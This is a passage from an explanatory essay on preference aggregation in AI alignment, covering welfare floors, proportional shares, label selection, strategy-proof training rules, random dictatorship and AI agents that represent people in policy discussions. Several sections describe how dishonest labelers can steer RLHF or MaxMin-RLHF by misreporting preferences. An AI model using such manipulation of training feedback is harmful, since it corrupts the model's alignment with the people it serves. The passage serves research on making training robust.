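Raising the floor by one point lowers total value by about 54 until the floor reaches 4.2. Above that, the 51 people also need protection, and total value falls by about 260 per point. The last row shows the highest possible floor, which gives the same result as maximin. Maximin is therefore the special case in which the developer sets the floor as high as possible, however much total value is lost over the last fraction of a point.

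Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, if each of the nine counts as about seven people, B and C have equal weighted totals. Any mixture of the two is then equally good, and the floor determines which one to use. A developer can thus state the protection it wants and calculate the weights from that, which is easier to explain to the public than a value of p.

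Where to put the floor is still a matter of judgment. One suggestion is that nobody should do worse than if the model answered at random. In the hundred-person example this is too demanding, because the only lottery that satisfies all three groups is the random choice itself. But a language model answers many questions, and people who lose on some can gain on others, so there is usually more room to improve. Another suggestion is to limit each person's loss to a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained.

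To see how floors would affect welfare in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues used 2,387 annotators' choices between AI-generated responses. They described each response by 15 features, estimated how much each annotator valued each feature, and calculated everyone's welfare under several rules. Welfare varied widely under the utilitarian rule, RLHF and random dictatorship, and under all three some annotators did worse than they would have with random answers. The main argument for random dictatorship is that it is strategy-proof in this setting. A floor kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but average welfare declined as the floor rose. Most of this decline came from protecting a few annotators at a large loss of welfare to everyone else.

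That finding could count for or against floors, depending on who the few are. They may be a minority with serious objections, whom the floor exists to protect, or people whose choices the 15 features describe badly, in which case a statistical error makes everyone else worse off. The guarantee covers only preferences that the features can express, and the calculation did not involve training a language model. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors has considerable power, though they point out that ordinary RLHF already distributes harm without anyone having to defend the result.

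### Proportional shares of the answers

Population-proportional learning, which Kihyun Kim, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model to give each answer in proportion to the number of people who rank it first, rather than to find one best compromise. They estimate these shares from pooled comparisons. The number of people who rank an option first cannot exceed the number who prefer it to the rival that does best against it. In the hundred-person example, these limits are 51 for A, 40 for B and 9 for C. They add up to 100, so they must be the true shares. If the limits add up to more than 100, several sets of shares may fit the data.

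Proportional shares give a very small group little protection, however badly the other answers suit it. With these shares, the nine people get an average value of 1.87, and the expected total is 472. A floor of 2 gives the nine more and also produces a higher total, 570. The 51 do better under proportional shares, with 5.42 instead of 4.75 under the floor.

### Whose feedback to collect

All these objectives depend on knowing what people want, but human labels are expensive, so developers often let a language model predict how a person would judge an answer. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a limited number of real labels between people when a model supplies the rest. They measure how accurately the training data represent each person, then apply a power-mean-type rule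 to these accuracies. One parameter, ρ, works much like p, and the rule can also give extra weight to people in a designated priority group.

Their algorithm repeatedly buys the label expected to raise this welfare measure most. Other AI models estimate each label's benefit in advance by identifying where the first model's predictions are probably wrong. Because each label improves the data for only one person, buying them one at a time in this way gives the best set of labels according to these estimates.

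Ding and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic personas, whose preferences stood in for human labels. In the main setting, with ρ = −5 and double weight for the priority group, buying 20 per cent of the labels achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement from buying all of them. In a small evaluation, 13 human raters gave the method's answers about the same average rank as those of a model trained on every label (2.30 against 2.31), but they ranked the latter's answers first more often.

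The choice of welfare function made little difference. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 improved the data's accuracy for the worst-represented tenth of personas by less than 0.3 percentage points. In the trained models, each measure of accuracy varied by at most 0.13 points across four welfare settings, while choosing labels by this method instead of at random improved accuracy by at least 0.37 points.

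The formula helps to explain why. In one collection, the data were initially about 82 per cent accurate for the average persona and 77 per cent for the worst-represented tenth. These accuracies are so close that even at ρ = −5, an improvement for someone at 77 per cent counts only about a quarter more than the same improvement for someone at 82 per cent. Doubling the priority group's weight had a much larger effect. With ρ at 1, it directed more than a third of the labels to a tenth of the personas and raised the accuracy of their data by 9 to 10 percentage points, but left everyone else somewhat worse off.

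Accurate data are also not the same as good outcomes. A developer could know exactly what the nine people want and still choose B.

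## When people misreport their preferences

Most of the comparisons so far assume that people report their preferences honestly. Suppose the hundred people report their values on a scale from 0 to 10 and know how the group will use them. If everyone is honest, C wins under maximin because nobody values it at less than 4. But if one of the 51 people who like A best reports 0 for both B and C, the lowest reported values become 1 for A and 0 for the other two, and A wins. That person gets an option worth 6 to them instead of one worth 4. If one of the 40 then reports 0 for A and C, every option has a minimum of 0 and maximin can't choose between them.

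The sum is harder to manipulate. B leads A by 260 points, and if one of the 51 reports 10 for A and 0 for B, the gap narrows by only 9. Nobody can change the result alone, but 29 of the 51 acting together can. If all 51 report 10 for A and 0 for the others, A beats B by 568 to 369. The 40 who favour B can't reverse this by exaggerating too. If everyone gives 10 to their favourite and 0 to the rest, the utilitarian rule just counts first choices, and A wins with 510 points to 400 for B and 90 for the third option.

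Maximin is also less fragile if it uses each group's average instead of individual values. To make A win, at least 41 of the 51 would then have to report 0 for B and C.

### What one dishonest labeler can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods of training on diverse preferences can be manipulated in the same way. In their model, an answer's value to a labeler is a weighted sum of known features, and a dishonest labeler judges answers using weights other than their own.

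One of their examples concerns MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-served group. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 on both detail and warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first labeler cares only about detail, and the second cares about both equally. If both are honest, the method picks A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth 0 to them. The method then picks B, which is actually worth 0.75 to the first labeler and 0.375 to the second.

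Methods that maximise total welfare can fail much more badly. Suppose nine labelers value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while a tenth values X at 0 and Y at 0.01. Y is also full of emoji, which nobody cares about. If reported values can go up to 10, the tenth labeler can claim to love emoji and report 10 for Y, which outweighs the other nine and reduces total welfare from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single labeler can do almost unlimited damage this way. Their proof assumes that everyone else's preferences are weak compared with the strongest that anyone can report, so a developer could limit the damage by capping each labeler's influence.

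### The price of strategy-proofness

Requiring strategy-proofness also sharply limits the welfare a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k labelers, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total welfare, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats training as an election and gives each answer its own feature, so labelers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategy-proof training method would then also be a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule, if deterministic, either has a dictator or has at most two possible winners.

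Suppose one of k voters is a dictator who ranks X first and Y second, while everyone else ranks Y first and X last. The rule picks X, which has a total value of about 1, although Y has a total of almost k. If the rule can only choose between two answers, everyone might agree that two other answers are the best, and the total value of the answer it picks would be close to 0.

The bound also covers rules that use chance, such as random dictatorship, which draws one person and follows their preference. Suppose every labeler has a different favourite but all rank Y second. The draw always produces an answer that only one person wants. The total is then about 1, while Y would give almost k.

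With 100 labelers, the guarantee is therefore at most 1 per cent. If no values are negative, random dictatorship always achieves at least this much, because each person has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite. The typical result can be far better. In the hundred-person example, even the worst choice of dictator selects A, which has a total value of 364 out of a possible 624, or 58 per cent.

### Taking the median

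To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and use medians:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that labeler's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights.
3. Train the model that does best under the least favourable medians the margins of error allow.

Suppose three labelers weight detail at −1, 2 and 5, so the median is 2. If the labeler at 5 reports 50, or the labeler at −1 reports −100, the median stays at 2, so neither gains by exaggerating. The labeler at −1 could move the median only by reporting a number above 2, which would push it further from −1.

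This reasoning treats each feature separately, so the method requires a model that can vary each feature without affecting the others. If more detail always meant less warmth, a labeler might get a result they prefer on one by lying about the other. When the features can vary independently, the trained model has as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. In effect, labelers vote for or against each feature.

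Even under these assumptions, the method is only approximately strategy-proof, because errors in estimating the weights can change a median's sign. The most a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. Each labeler's comparisons must also cover every direction in which a false report could push the model, whereas ordinary guarantees require good data only about the best model.

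The bound on lost welfare is roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which is hard to meet when many labelers judge only a few answers.

The first term also depends on the proof's questionable assumption that the median weight approaches the average as the number of labelers grows. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. In the hundred-person example, a move from A to B makes 60 people worse off by 1 each and 40 people better off by 8 each. The median change is a loss of 1, but the average is a gain of 2.6, and adding more people in the same proportions wouldn't close the gap. The median protects against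 exaggeration because, like majority rule, it doesn't reflect how much people care.

### Deciding query by query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also assumes that values are weighted sums of features, but it describes rules that are exactly strategy-proof. Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues treat a deployed model as making a long series of choices, each between two answers. A person's welfare is the total value they get from these choices.

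Some rules decide each choice by a separate vote in which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to win. Majority voting is one example. Random dictatorship is another, since it gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. Under these rules, you can't gain by misreporting your preferences, because voting against the answer you prefer can't help you on that choice and doesn't affect the others.

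Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that RLHF comes close to such a rule if the choices in training match those in deployment and the model picks each answer with the probability that its reward model predicts. Each person's expected welfare is then the same as if the model copied the judgment of a labeler drawn at random for each choice. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, and each has the same chance of being drawn for every choice, this procedure is random dictatorship.

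If people's judgments are noisy, RLHF is open to manipulation. Someone with a weak preference might honestly pick their preferred answer only 60 per cent of the time, but the more often they pick it, the more they gain. If everyone exaggerates like this, RLHF approaches random dictatorship.

But this exaggeration also destroys information about how much people care. In the noisy version of the hundred-person example, Nash learning chose B because people with weak preferences often picked the other option. If the 51 pick A every time, A beats B by 57 to 43 and C by 60 to 40, so Nash learning chooses A. The guarantees that Gölz and colleagues proved for Nash learning therefore depend on labelers not acting more certain than they are.

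These results are consistent with those of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to choices among at least three options, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues break the model's behaviour into choices between two, where majority voting is strategy-proof. In the earlier Borda example, a voter ranked B last to help A win the whole election. Here, ranking B below C would make the model more likely to choose C over B, which the voter would not want. Both groups also agree that RLHF with noisy labels is open to manipulation, and that strategy-proof rules can lose a great deal of welfare.

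### Random dictatorship on real preferences

In the hundred-person example, random dictatorship gives the same result as proportional shares. The expected total of 472 is 76 per cent of the 624 that B would provide.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how much random dictatorship can lose. Their result looks worse than the 1/k bound because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss between the two answers, so a person's welfare can be negative. Suppose that, compared with the coin toss, the first answer gives one person 100 units of welfare and takes 1 from each of 99 others, and the second does the reverse. Total welfare is 1 under the first answer and −1 under the second. Random dictatorship picks the second answer 99 per cent of the time, so on average it does worse than the coin toss.

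They also estimated the loss from people's actual choices in four settings. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people who prefer each answer.

| Choices about | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Which AI response is better | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
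| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is smaller when people agree more, because the draw then usually selects someone who shares the majority's view. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the losses as limited. That is fair compared with the theoretical worst case, but a quarter of the possible benefit on AI responses is still a large loss. The food data also came from only 19 people.

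These percentages depend on the starting point. In the hundred-person example, choosing an option completely at random gives an average total of 466. Random dictatorship adds only 6 of the 158 points possible above that, so it loses 96 per cent when measured from 466, compared with 24 per cent when measured from zero.

The figures also compare random dictatorship with a utilitarian rule that receives honest reports. They do not show how much welfare the utilitarian rule would lose if people lied, which a developer would need to know to choose between the two rules.

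### Paying for honest reports

Payments can sometimes make honest reporting each person's best strategy without sacrificing total welfare. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism chooses the option with the largest total reported value and charges each person for the loss that their report causes everyone else. Suppose Ann values option A at 5, Bob values option B at 3, and Cal values B at 1. A wins by 5 to 4, and Ann pays 4 because without her B would have won, which is worth 4 to Bob and Cal together. Bob could make B win by claiming to value it at 5, but he would then pay 4 (the 5 that Ann lost minus the 1 that Cal gained) for an outcome worth only 3 to him.

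Several research groups have adapted such payments to AI training, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives impractical in many real applications. Charging people for influence also favours the rich, as in quadratic voting with real money. Braverman gives everyone an equal budget of tokens instead. He proves that honesty is then nearly the best strategy if the procedure converges and people spend their tokens almost as well as they could have with hindsight.

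Like quadratic voting, these payments are vulnerable to collusion. Strategy-proofness only means that nobody can gain by lying alone. If all 51 people who prefer A in the hundred-person example report 10, 0 and 0, A wins by 199 points. No single report then changes the result, so nobody pays anything.

### Losing by taking part

People may also do better by not voting. The participation criterion requires that nobody gets a worse result by voting honestly than by not voting. The utilitarian rule meets it, because an honest ballot adds the most to the options the voter likes best. Maximin meets it too, even though a single false report can change the outcome.

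Condorcet rules can violate it. Suppose again that two of the 51 people switch to the ranking C, A, B, so that 49 people rank the options A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and 11 rank them C, A, B. The group votes between A and C, then between the winner and B. This procedure always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. Here, C beats A by 51 to 49 and then loses to B by 89 to 11, so the 11 get their last choice. If three of them had stayed at home, A would have beaten C by 49 to 48 and then B by 57 to 40, and all 11 would have got their second choice.

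Some Condorcet rules avoid this problem when there are only three options. But the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, every Condorcet rule sometimes leaves a voter worse off for taking part. Copeland's rule, which results from training on majority labels, is a Condorcet rule, so a developer who uses it can't honestly promise volunteers that taking part will never leave them worse off.

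### What people do when they can influence the result

Researchers have much less evidence about how often people misreport their preferences than about whether they could gain by it. Colorado's legislators reportedly withheld credits from bills they expected to pass anyway, which was strategic but hardly dishonest. Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues nor Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how often labelers lie. Paid labelers may have little reason to lie, since many will never use the model they help train. People who volunteer to rate political posts or vote on policy have more reason to misreport because they care more about the outcome.

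People can also gain influence without lying about their preferences. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that interview people and then represent them in a group discussion. Each agent sends one message per round, and another AI drafts the group's policy and revises it after each round. The researchers first ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one its simulated person wanted.

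Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating the desired budget in numbers also helped, and honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later in a round had more influence. So did those running on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large had less. Asking agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference. With so many discussions, even a small effect could be statistically significant. Still, people with identical preferences could have unequal influence because one wrote better instructions or had a better model.

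In a second experiment, 746 people tried three ways of contributing to a budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy. Being represented by an agent thus closed about half of the gap between the single AI and direct participation on these ratings, and about two-thirds on a separate satisfaction questionnaire. But 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were more inclined to prefer being represented over speaking for themselves.

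If users could write their agents' instructions, many might therefore tell them to be more aggressive. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers assigned the agents' behaviour and told the agents to be honest. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns to speak, but have not tested this. Limiting message length might also help, but wouldn't remove the advantage of having a better model.

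### When strategy-proofness is worth its price

In the hundred-person example, the utilitarian rule gives a total of 624 if people are honest and 364 if the 51 successfully exaggerate. Random dictatorship gives 472 either way. A developer who cares only about the expected total should choose random dictatorship only if the chance of successful exaggeration is above about 58 per cent. The threshold would be lower if manipulation could do more damage, as in the emoji example.

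The case for strategy-proofness is strongest when a few people each have a lot of influence, care strongly about the result and can predict how others will respond. A panel of ten industry representatives choosing rules for an AI system might fit this description. The case is weaker for thousands of labelers who each judge a few answers, because none of them can expect to affect the result much and few know what the others have said.

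Making a mechanism strategy-proof can also defeat the purpose of choosing it. Peters's theorem shows that no proportional committee rule that meets his other conditions is strategy-proof. Welfare floors can also be manipulated. With a floor of 2 in the hundred-person example, the nine could raise the chance of C from 25 to 40 per cent by reporting that B is worth 0 to them instead of 1. Replacing the floor with random dictatorship would prevent this, but it would cut the chance of C to 9 per cent and leave the nine with less than the floor guarantees. It would be better to check claims of serious harm against other evidence.

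Simpler precautions may often be enough. Limiting the range of allowed reports reduces the damage one person can do, and averaging within groups makes maximin much harder to manipulate. Organisers also need to prevent people from opening several accounts, since random dictatorship gives someone with ten accounts ten chances of being drawn.

Honest labels also can't correct unfair choices elsewhere in the process. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) argues that the public has a stake in every stage of development, from whether to build a system at all to which data and objectives to use, but that a small number of people usually make these decisions. Under random dictatorship, whoever recruits the labelers decides how likely each view is to prevail, so they can influence the result without misreporting anything.
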